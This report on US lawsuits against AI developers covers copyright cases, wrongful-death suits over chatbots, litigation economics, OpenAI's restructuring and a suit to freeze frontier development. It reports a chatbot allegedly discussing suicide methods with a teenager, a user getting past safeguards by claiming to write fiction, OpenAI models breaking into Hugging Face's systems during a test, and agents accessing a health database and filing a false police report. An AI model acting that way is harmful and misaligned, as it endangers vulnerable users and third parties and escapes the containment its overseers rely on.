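Copyright owners, injured users and bereaved families can sue an AI developer for money, and they can force it to hand over documents that its own lawyers would have to keep secret. By 29 August 2026, copyright owners had filed 138 suits against AI companies in the United States, according to *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map of the litigation by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Suits over deaths that families blame on chatbots are newer. All the cases below are American.

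### What lawyers do at each stage

A claimant's lawyers first investigate whether the case is worth bringing. If a family believes that a chatbot contributed to a death, a junior lawyer reads the conversations, which may run to thousands of pages, builds a timeline and checks the deadline for suing. A partner then decides whether to risk the firm's money. In a copyright case, the junior lawyer checks when each author registered each book with the US Copyright Office, because late registration can cost the author most of the damages. The developer's lawyers usually start work when a complaint or a letter threatening to sue arrives, and their first job is to stop the company from deleting relevant logs and messages.

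The *complaint* sets out the alleged facts and the legal claims. Junior lawyers draft much of it, while senior lawyers choose the court, the defendants and the legal theories. Some of these theories are new. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her dose of the drug that kept her alive. They argue that the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

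The developer normally answers with a *motion to dismiss*, which argues that the claimant should lose even if every alleged fact is true. Associates on each side research and draft the written arguments, and partners present them to the judge. A dismissal isn't always final. In November 2026 a judge dismissed music publishers' claims that Anthropic and its chief executive had copied lyrics from more than 20,000 songs, but let the publishers rewrite their complaint, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported.

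Discovery usually takes the most time and money. The developer's junior lawyers read internal messages, pick out the relevant ones and list those the company wants to withhold as privileged. The claimants' junior lawyers search the documents they receive for evidence. Senior lawyers question witnesses under oath in *depositions* and argue in court over what each side must produce.

The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI has involved repeated disputes over what evidence the company must hand over. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million user conversations. Later that month, according to Law360, she rejected its claim of privilege and ordered it to produce its in-house lawyers' messages about training datasets it had deleted. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026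 she also ordered it to produce parts of its president's journal and 88 million older outputs. A district judge can overturn a magistrate judge's orders, so the losing side often argues the issue again. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* calls the demand for user chats an invasion of privacy and says the company complied after its appeal.

Both sides also hire experts. In a copyright case, a computer scientist may measure how often a model reproduces articles, and an economist may estimate lost sales. In a case over a suicide, a psychiatrist may give an opinion on what led to it. Junior lawyers check the experts' calculations and past testimony. Senior lawyers try to persuade the judge to exclude the other side's expert as unreliable. Exclusion can end a case that depends on that expert's evidence.

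Either side can then ask for *summary judgment*, a ruling without a trial, if the important facts are not in dispute. Most cases that get past this stage settle. Partners negotiate, often with a mediator, while associates work out what the claims are worth. At a trial, senior lawyers question witnesses in front of the jury, and junior lawyers prepare exhibits and research objections overnight. A defence firm bills by the hour throughout, but the claimants' firm usually earns nothing until the case ends.

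### Bartz v. Anthropic

US law allows people to copy a work without permission if the copying is *fair use*. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the work. A use is more likely to be fair if it is *transformative*, meaning that it serves a new purpose, and less likely if it produces a substitute for the original. EU law has no equivalent general rule, but it lets companies mine data from works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out.

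A court can treat obtaining a book differently from training a model on it. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers sued Anthropic in San Francisco in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that it was fair use to train a language model on books and to scan print books that Anthropic had bought, but not to download millions of books from pirate websites to keep in a permanent library.

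Alsup then allowed the three writers to represent everyone in the same position. This *class certification* raised the potential damages, because copyright law sets them per work, at between $750 and $150,000 for most infringements, with the top of the range reserved for wilful copying. The class eventually covered 482,460 works, so the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion. The two sides agreed to settle in August 2025, a little over three months before the trial date.

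Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup left the bench, approved the $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the sum at about $3,000 per work, four times the usual statutory minimum but only about 2 per cent of the theoretical maximum. In the order, she found the settlement fair because the authors could have ended up with nothing. A jury might have sided with Anthropic, which had already asked the appeals court to undo the class certification.

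The class is much smaller than the pirated library because it includes only books with a standard identifying number that their owners had registered with the Copyright Office in time. Authors and publishers had claimed 91.3 per cent of the listed works by April 2026, and the owners of only 1,802 works had opted out. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and the copies it made from them, but it doesn't have to delete or retrain any model. The settlement doesn't license future training, because the authors gave up claims only over past copying and training. They kept any claims over what Claude writes and over Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards.

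The two lead firms, Lieff Cabraser and Susman Godfrey, first asked for $300 million in fees, then reduced the request to $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded $101,561,111, nearly 6.8 per cent of the fund. She counted 34,381.6 hours, about a third of them not yet worked, at rates of $550 to $2,250 an hour. She then multiplied the total of about $27 million by 3.75 to reward the result and the risk of earning nothing. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), from a group that represents authors who favour wide access to their work, calculates that the award comes to $2,953 an hour. Each of the three lead claimants received $15,000.

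About $2,855 per listed work remains after fees, expenses and administration costs, and authors often have to share it with their publishers. The first payments, of about 70 per cent of each award, were expected in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website.

### The New York Times case and the appeals

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its case has become the main test of whether training a chatbot on copyrighted work is fair use. According to WBHM's *Judge allows ‘New York Times’ copyright case against OpenAI to go forward*, the Times argues that ChatGPT's use of its journalism is not transformative because the chatbot reproduces the paper's original reporting. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of five news organisations each asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment.

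The publishers rely on a count of 10.8 million articles that OpenAI took, while OpenAI relies on a count of 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. OpenAI's figure helps it argue that ChatGPT doesn't replace the newspaper. The figure is less relevant to whether copying the articles for training was lawful, and it wouldn't include chatbot answers that paraphrase a story closely enough to save the reader a visit to the Times' website. The 88 million older outputs may also show a different rate of verbatim reproduction, because they date from before OpenAI installed a filter to block it.

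The federal government supports OpenAI, arguing that restricting language models through a misunderstanding of fair use would hold back scientific progress and prosperity (United States, 2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that OpenAI published extracts from that filing and 19 others on its side. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a middle position, telling the court that training was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. That distinction may matter more each year, because chatbots increasingly search the web instead of relying on what they learned in training.

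Judge Stein had not ruled by early November. The final written arguments were due on 6 November, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). The losing side will almost certainly appeal.

The first US appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training decided against the developer. ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, from its competitor Westlaw. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, held that this was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and emphasised that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

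Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, reads it as bad news for chatbot developers in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, which supports OpenAI in the Times case, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got fair use wrong. The facts favour a narrow reading. ROSS's tool didn't generate text, and it competed with Westlaw more directly than chatbots compete with most books, as Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* before the ruling. The decision also doesn't bind the courts in California and New York that are hearing the largest cases. It would be most useful to a newspaper that can show readers using a chatbot instead of its website.

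Evidence of that kind can decide a case. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), another California judge thought that training on copyrighted books would usually be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing works. He still ruled for Meta, since the plaintiffs had not produced evidence of such harm. Contreras, a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes the result to "poor lawyering" (2026). Several of the briefs supporting OpenAI attack the market-flooding theory, so Judge Stein may have to decide whether to accept it.

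Music publishers are testing the same questions in an older suit over Anthropic's use of song lyrics. At a hearing in October 2026, the judge suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At another that month, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about Claude's outputs, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Two further appeals, *Doe v. GitHub* in the Ninth Circuit and *Raw Story v. OpenAI* in the Second, are mainly about developers removing authors' names and copyright notices, so neither is likely to settle whether training is fair use.

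### How families sue over chatbots

Families who sue over a death usually rely on product liability and negligence. In a *design defect* claim, they argue that the product was more dangerous than it needed to be. In California they can show either that it was less safe than an ordinary user would expect or that the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. A chatbot that keeps a suicidal teenager talking late into the night might fail either test if the developer could have made it end the conversation. In a *failure to warn* claim, families argue that the company knew, or should have known, of a danger and didn't tell users or parents.

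In their defence, developers can argue that a chatbot is a service, not a product, which would defeat the design claim but not a negligence claim. They can also invoke the First Amendment, which protects speech and users' right to receive it, and Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields online platforms from liability for content that someone else provides. Section 230 fits chatbots much less well than social networks, because chatbots write their own answers rather than publish users' posts.

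*Causation* is often the hardest part to prove. The family has to show that the product was a substantial cause of the death. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation, though they make exceptions. A teenager may also have been depressed before using the app. Chat logs make causation easier to prove than in most suicide cases, because they record the product's messages to the user, often up to the last hours.

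*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test of these arguments. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on free speech grounds.

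In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not where they concerned ideas in the conversations. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, so the company could raise its free-speech defence again with more evidence. She didn't rule on Section 230 because the company had not relied on it in its motion to dismiss.

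Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on confidential terms. The agreement made the trial planned for that November unnecessary, and the case produced no appellate ruling that would bind other courts.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, even though OpenAI's monitoring had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. That autumn they added the more serious allegation that OpenAI had knowingly relaxed its rules for such conversations before he died.

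OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards in breach of the terms of use. The last argument may not persuade a jury, because if a teenager can get past a safeguard by saying he is writing a story, his parents can argue that this is the defect. The case appears to be pending.

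Many similar cases have followed. Tech Justice Law, a nonprofit that worked with the Edelson firm on the Raines' case, had filed about a dozen suits against OpenAI in California's state courts before October 2026. It then helped file four more, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). California's courts have grouped many of the cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, so that one judge can decide shared questions once. State attorneys general have separately sued OpenAI over similar harms.

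### The economics of a contingency-fee case

Families rarely have the money to sue a developer, so their lawyers usually work for a *contingency fee*, a share of the money if they win and nothing if they lose. A firm considering a case therefore multiplies the likely damages by the chance of winning and by its share, then subtracts its costs. The figures in the table are invented.

| | One death | One of 20 grouped deaths | Dangerous release, nobody hurt yet |
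| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damages if the claimant wins | $10 million | $10 million | None |
| Chance of winning | 30% | 30% | Close to zero |
| Lawyers' share | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Expected fee | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | None |
| Cost of staff, experts and discovery | $900,000 | $330,000 | $900,000 |
| Expected profit or loss | $300,000 profit | $870,000 profit | $900,000 loss |

The single-death case is worth taking if the firm has at least a 22.5 per cent chance of winning. Grouping cases lowers that threshold considerably. If $600,000 of the cost goes on work that every case needs, such as studying how the developer designed the chatbot, 20 cases can share that cost, and the firm breaks even with about an 8 per cent chance of winning each one. But grouping also links the risks, because one ruling that a chatbot's output is protected speech could defeat all 20 cases.

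The last column shows why the market for lawyers does little to reduce catastrophic risk. Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million, ten times the damages for the death. But that is only about 30 cents for each American, and a claimant usually cannot recover damages for a risk that hasn't yet caused an injury. After a disaster, many victims could sue, but a developer worth $50 billion could pay them at most 5 per cent of their losses, and the lawsuits would come too late to prevent the disaster. Advocacy groups that sue to halt frontier development don't depend on a share of damages, though they face other legal obstacles.

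Lawyers may take copyright cases even when each loss is small. An author's loss from one pirated copy might be no more than the price of the book. Lawyers took the case because Congress has set minimum damages for each work and a class action combined claims over nearly half a million works. Martínez-Olguín's multiplier also rewarded the firms for the risk. If they were paid 3.75 times their normal rates for each win, they could lose almost three out of four such cases and still cover their usual fees.

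A legislature could do the same for safety by setting a fixed sum that each user could claim when a developer breaks its own safety framework. Under the New York and Illinois frontier laws, by contrast, only the attorney general can sue. Letting users claim fixed sums would have a drawback, because it would give lawyers a financial incentive to look for technical breaches that endangered nobody.

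Companies hacked by AI models could also sue the developers. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, Hugging Face became an identifiable victim with costs it could prove. Such claims may be the first private lawsuits over how developers contain dangerous models, though companies that do business with a developer may prefer not to sue it.

### Did the lawsuits change the companies?

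The table lists some of the clearest changes, with the lawsuit closest to each and other possible causes.

| Change | Connection to a lawsuit | Other possible causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic must destroy pirated books (2026) | The *Bartz* settlement requires it | None |
| Udio, a music generator, stops users downloading songs (2025) | Followed its settlement with Universal Music | Udio also wanted a licence |
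| Anthropic buys and scans print books (2024) | Began before *Bartz* | Earlier suits against other developers; general legal caution |
| OpenAI adds parental controls (September 2025) | Promised on the day the Raines sued | Warnings from state attorneys general; existing plans |
| Character.AI bars under-18s from open-ended chats (November 2025) | Thirteen months after *Garcia* | A federal inquiry; a Senate bill; suits by other families |

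The evidence that lawsuits have changed what AI companies do is strongest where a settlement required the change. Anthropic would have had little reason to destroy its pirated files without its settlement, and Udio changed its product as part of a deal with a company that was suing it.

Anthropic's book purchases are harder to attribute to a lawsuit. The company had moved towards buying print books months before Bartz sued, so her case can't have been the cause. But according to Judge Alsup's 2025 ruling, it had become less keen on pirated books for legal reasons. Fear of liability therefore probably changed its conduct, even though no single lawsuit did. The *Bartz* ruling gives other developers a reason to buy books too, because it makes them much safer to train on than pirated copies.

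On the day the Raines sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and promised parental controls. It launched the controls about a month later and started estimating users' ages soon afterwards. OpenAI is unlikely to have conceived and built the controls in a month, so the lawsuit more likely sped up their release than prompted OpenAI to develop them. Meta announced parental controls for its own AI characters in October 2025, although the best-known suits over chatbot deaths were against other companies. This suggests that publicity and regulators also played a large part.

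The evidence that litigation changed Character.AI's behavior is weaker still. The company announced some safety features on the day Garcia sued, but kept open-ended chats available to teenagers for another year. By the time it ended them, it faced several more lawsuits and pressure from Washington. *Garcia* contributed to that pressure by bringing the story to the public and showing that such a claim could survive a motion to dismiss.

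These changes don't show that users are safer. A teenager can open an account without linking it to a parent's, and software that guesses ages will mistake some teenagers for adults and some adults for teenagers. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege that some of its guardrails are still easy to get around, according to Bernard and Hendrix. A better test would use data held by the companies to compare how often chatbots respond dangerously to users in crisis before and after each change.

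### Defensive companies and hidden documents

Critics argue that lawsuits make companies defensive. A developer that fears a jury may add disclaimers that few people read, or make its chatbot give a hotline number whenever a user mentions sadness, which could drive away lonely people who needed to talk. It may also avoid recording bad news, as Meta's lawyers appear to have advised in the case over social media and teenagers.

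Discovery is the best answer to that criticism, because it can reveal facts that a company would never volunteer. In *Bartz*, the authors originally knew about one collection of pirated books. Discovery uncovered much larger downloads, and Martínez-Olguín acknowledged that the lawyers had enlarged the class by finding them. In the chatbot cases, discovery could reveal how often OpenAI's monitoring flagged suicidal users, what staff proposed to do in response and who rejected those proposals. System cards don't normally contain that information. Regulators can also demand documents, and Reuters obtained Meta's chatbot rules without a lawsuit, but regulators and journalists don't take up every family's case.

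The objection seems weaker than the reply, at least for harms that have already happened. A company that keeps no safety records looks reckless to a jury, and courts can penalize it for deleting records once a lawsuit is foreseeable. The frontier laws also require developers to document some of their risk assessments, so they can't avoid written records entirely.

But much of what discovery reveals stays secret. Courts issue *protective orders* that forbid lawyers from sharing confidential documents outside the case, so a lawyer who reads an alarming safety memo usually can't pass it to researchers or reporters. In the Times case, redactions cover much of what each side considers its strongest material, according to PPC Land. Documents are most likely to become public at a trial, and settlements prevent trials. Under professional rules, the client decides whether to settle, so a lawyer who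 took *Garcia* hoping to expose how Character.AI treated children would have had to accept the settlement if Megan Garcia wanted it.

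## Can lawsuits and court briefs by advocates make AI safer?

*Strategic litigation* means bringing a lawsuit mainly for its effect on people outside the case. A family that sues over a death usually wants compensation or an admission of fault, whereas an advocacy group may want a precedent or a court order that changes how a whole industry behaves. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, says in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) that its litigation can "impact policy and meaningfully slow abuses of power".

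Advocates' clearest success against an AI developer so far came from letters to two state attorneys general who had legal power over OpenAI's restructuring, rather than from a lawsuit.

### Obstacles to suing over a future harm

A claimant needs *standing*, which in US federal courts means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A future injury counts only if it is imminent. A dangerous model may put everyone at some risk, but judges usually leave risks that everyone shares to legislators. Lawyers doubted that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*.

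Advocates can avoid this problem by suing over something that has already happened. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued several federal agencies on 1 September 2026 for records about frontier models (*Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). The group says in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* that the government now chooses which companies may release such models, under a process that no statute authorises. If an agency refuses or ignores a request for records, the requester can sue without proving that any model is dangerous.

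The claimant also needs a suitable legal claim. Negligence and product liability normally require an injury, so advocates who want to prevent one need a different basis for suing, such as charity law or *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or property.

The court must also be able to order something useful. An *injunction* is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Judges have to word it precisely enough for the defendant to know what would violate it, and they are reluctant to supervise an industry.

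When a suit seeks only an injunction, donors normally pay the lawyers, because there are no damages for a contingency-fee firm to share. California courts can make a losing defendant pay the legal fees of a claimant who enforced an important public right, but the claimant may have to fund years of work first.

### Not For Private Gain and OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed to turn that company into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control.

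A charity must use its assets for its charitable purpose. If it does not, members of the public generally cannot sue, so the attorney general acts for them. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, so the attorneys general of both states could investigate the plan and ask a court to block it. OpenAI therefore needed some assurance that neither would object.

In April 2025 a coalition that included former OpenAI employees and law professors wrote to both attorneys general, asking them to stop the plan. The charity existed to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most tasks, benefits humanity. The coalition argued that control of the company was the charity's most important asset, and that no payment could replace the power to stop a dangerous release.

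OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The coalition wrote again that month, arguing that the revised plan still weakened the nonprofit's authority. In September 2025 Public Citizen asked the attorneys general to reject a plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the company.

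Both attorneys general allowed the restructuring in October 2025, but with conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted 20 conditions in a report on how they were working. The table lists some of the most relevant to safety.

| Condition | The campaign's assessment, September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | Potentially noncompliant, given the Hugging Face breach and other incidents |
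| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes or halt a release | Compliant |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant; no sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| At least one director besides the committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined; due by late October 2026 |
| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | To be determined; first report due soon |
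| Leaders meet the attorneys general's staff regularly | Presumed compliant; nothing public |

The campaign rated 13 of the 20 conditions as met or presumably met, and three as potentially breached. Eight of the 13 were only presumed met, because OpenAI discloses so little. For example, it has not published the contract that gives the committee its right to approve the company's actions, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security".

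The campaign complained mainly about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company's software for monitoring models' reasoning did not run on the tests involved. The campaign could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the models.

It also objected to a safety framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework commits it to working with outside evaluators, while under the new one it only "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI can be fined under SB 53 for breaking the new framework, so the weaker commitment is the one the state can enforce.

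OpenAI has some evidence that the committee works. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs it, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested delays to models and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the company had not resisted. After the breach, OpenAI promised new safeguards and an updated Preparedness Framework, and said the committee would oversee its investigation. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said the nonprofit lacks safety researchers because the company "does AI research and ensures safety". That explains who does the research, but the committee's part-time directors still need people who can check what the company tells them.

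The conditions mostly protect powers that already existed. According to SecurityWeek's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter told the Associated Press that they largely confirmed his committee's authority. They are useful because OpenAI can no longer remove those powers without breaking its agreements with the two states. The agreements also let the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

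It is uncertain how much credit the letters deserve, because Delaware's attorney general was reviewing the plan before the coalition wrote them. In its May 2025 explanation, OpenAI credited both civic leaders and the attorneys general. The campaign still calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public".

### The briefs in Musk v. OpenAI

An *amicus brief* is a written argument from someone who is not a party to a case but wants to inform the court. Its author does not need standing, so advocates can raise an issue in a lawsuit they could not have brought themselves.

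Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed the charitable mission he had donated to support. In December 2024 Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, filed a brief supporting Musk's request for an injunction against OpenAI's restructuring into a profit-seeking company. Encode argued that the public had a strong interest in keeping such powerful technology under a charity that must put safety first. It warned that a profit-seeking company would have little reason to honour OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival came close to building AGI.

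Twelve former OpenAI employees offered a brief of their own in April 2025. They said the company's leaders had cited the nonprofit's control to recruit and keep staff, and that ending that control would violate the mission those staff had joined to serve.

Neither brief won the case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had refused the injunction in March 2025 because Musk had not shown that he was likely to succeed, and an argument about the public interest cannot make up for that. OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control less than a month after the former employees filed their brief, but did not cite it as a reason. A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Jurors do not normally read amicus briefs, so the briefs probably had no effect on the verdict.

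Musk's failed lawsuit still produced useful evidence. In 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether his committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. At the trial he had to answer under oath, and the campaign then used his testimony to judge whether OpenAI was meeting the conditions set by the attorneys general.

### The suit to freeze frontier development

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the four nonprofits want two injunctions. One would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system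 more capable than their best on the day of filing. The other would stop them from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful" and "unfair" business practices. To show that a practice is unlawful, a claimant can borrow a rule from another area of law, such as public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including having AI systems improve themselves and deploying systems that hack other people's computers.

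The choice of law also helps with standing. A private claimant under this statute must have lost money or property, but in 2023 California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can qualify by spending resources, apart from the cost of the lawsuit, to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission. The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In 2024 the US Supreme Court took a stricter view of such spending, so their argument for standing would be weaker in a federal court.

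Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes AI agents gaining access to an Australian government health database and sending a false report to Philadelphia's police. The nonprofits also quote the companies' own warnings, including the one about insurance in Anthropic's prospectus. Those warnings make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but an executive's estimate of the risk does not prove that a particular model will soon injure anyone.

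According to Bot Mutiny, the companies had not responded in court by 13 November, and no judge had ruled. The companies will probably argue that the nonprofits lack standing and that the harm is speculative. They can also ask the judge to leave the question to legislators, since California courts may decline an unfair competition case that would require them to set complex economic policy. SB 53 supports that argument because it shows that California's legislature already regulates frontier developers, and it requires disclosure without banning development. However, a law that regulates an activity does not necessarily permit everything it doesn't ban.

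Defendants are likely to raise constitutional defences too. When xAI challenged Colorado's AI law, it argued that the law restricted speech, burdened interstate commerce and was too vague, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Vagueness could also be a practical problem for the nonprofits. If a new model were better at programming but worse at biology, a judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable" overall.

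Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety failures persuasive but the case for a freeze much harder to make. He objects that the nonprofits equate developers' incomplete understanding of their models with having no control over them. People also use aircraft and medicines that they can't predict perfectly. A narrower order, such as one requiring developers to isolate hacking tests from the internet, would have a better chance because failures to do so have already caused intrusions.

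State attorneys general can seek similar orders without proving an injury of their own. The Florida Attorney General is suing OpenAI under a statute that authorises cases in the public interest. In September 2026 Florida asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in November, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. But it had already slowed training in August after the Hugging Face breach, so the breach may have influenced the pause more than the lawsuit did.

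### Who employs lawyers for this work

Few organisations employ lawyers mainly to litigate over AI safety. Three people from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and two from Encode signed the September 2026 report on OpenAI. LASST also represents the nonprofits in the November suit, alongside Gerstein Harrow and the firm of Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. Public Citizen and Protect Democracy are larger, but much of their work is on other subjects. Nobody appears to publish a count of these jobs, but the names on the filings suggest there are dozens at most.

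Junior lawyers can enter the field through fellowships. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, a legal fellow explains the institute's amicus brief in xAI's federal challenge to a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The case is on appeal after a lower court refused to suspend the law. Filing a brief to defend an existing law costs far less than bringing a new case.

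A lawyer with another job can write such a brief for free (*pro bono*) if their firm has no conflict of interest, though many large firms do when the opponent is an AI developer. In a federal appeal, the brief is normally due within seven days of the main brief of the side it supports and can run to about 6,500 words, so the work takes weeks. The author must disclose whether a party helped to write or pay for it. Judges have the most reason to read a brief that adds something the parties left out, such as an engineer's account of how models escape a test environment.

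Litigators can also recruit experts. The nonprofits in the November suit will need witnesses who can explain how likely another escape is and defend their methods under questioning. Other lawyers can draft a model complaint for an attorney general or advocacy group to adapt after an incident. Public Citizen does something similar for legislators. In August 2025, it published a model state law on the use of AI in healthcare coverage decisions.

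### Losing cases and facing subpoenas

Losing a case can leave advocates worse off than not suing. If a California appeals court held that catastrophic risk from AI was too speculative to justify an injunction, developers would cite the ruling even after the evidence of risk had grown stronger. A ruling that training a model is protected speech could also weaken state laws on frontier AI. Climate campaigners had a similar setback in 2011, when the US Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act had displaced federal nuisance claims against power companies over their carbon emissions.

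Using executives' warnings as evidence may also prompt a company's lawyers to advise its leaders to say less about the danger, which would leave the public and legislators less informed.

People who oppose a slowdown can also sue. A group of AI users has brought an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The users claim that the developers' public agreement to "pace the frontier" unlawfully limits competition. If the users win, developers will find it riskier to agree on the kind of restraint that the nonprofits want a judge to impose.

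Advocates may also become targets in other people's lawsuits. While defending itself against Musk, OpenAI sent a *subpoena*, a legal demand for documents, to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at his home. It also subpoenaed several other nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics, which is a fair question for an organisation that has filed a brief on his side. But Calvin said the company also demanded his communications about SB 53, which had little to do with Musk's claims.

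In federal court, a recipient normally has no more than 14 days to object to a subpoena for documents, and an organisation with only a few staff may have to drop other work to meet that deadline. Advocates who plan to file a brief against a developer should arrange for a lawyer beforehand and keep careful records of who funds them. Calvin still signed the report on OpenAI a year after the subpoena, but he is a lawyer and has an organisation's support. A former employee with neither legal training nor that support might decide not to sign a brief.

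## Who represents whistleblowers and employees at AI companies?

Employees who want to warn outsiders about an AI developer usually need their own lawyer, because the company's lawyers represent the company. A few law firms and nonprofits advise these employees before they speak out and represent them if their employer retaliates.

### Dangers that break no law

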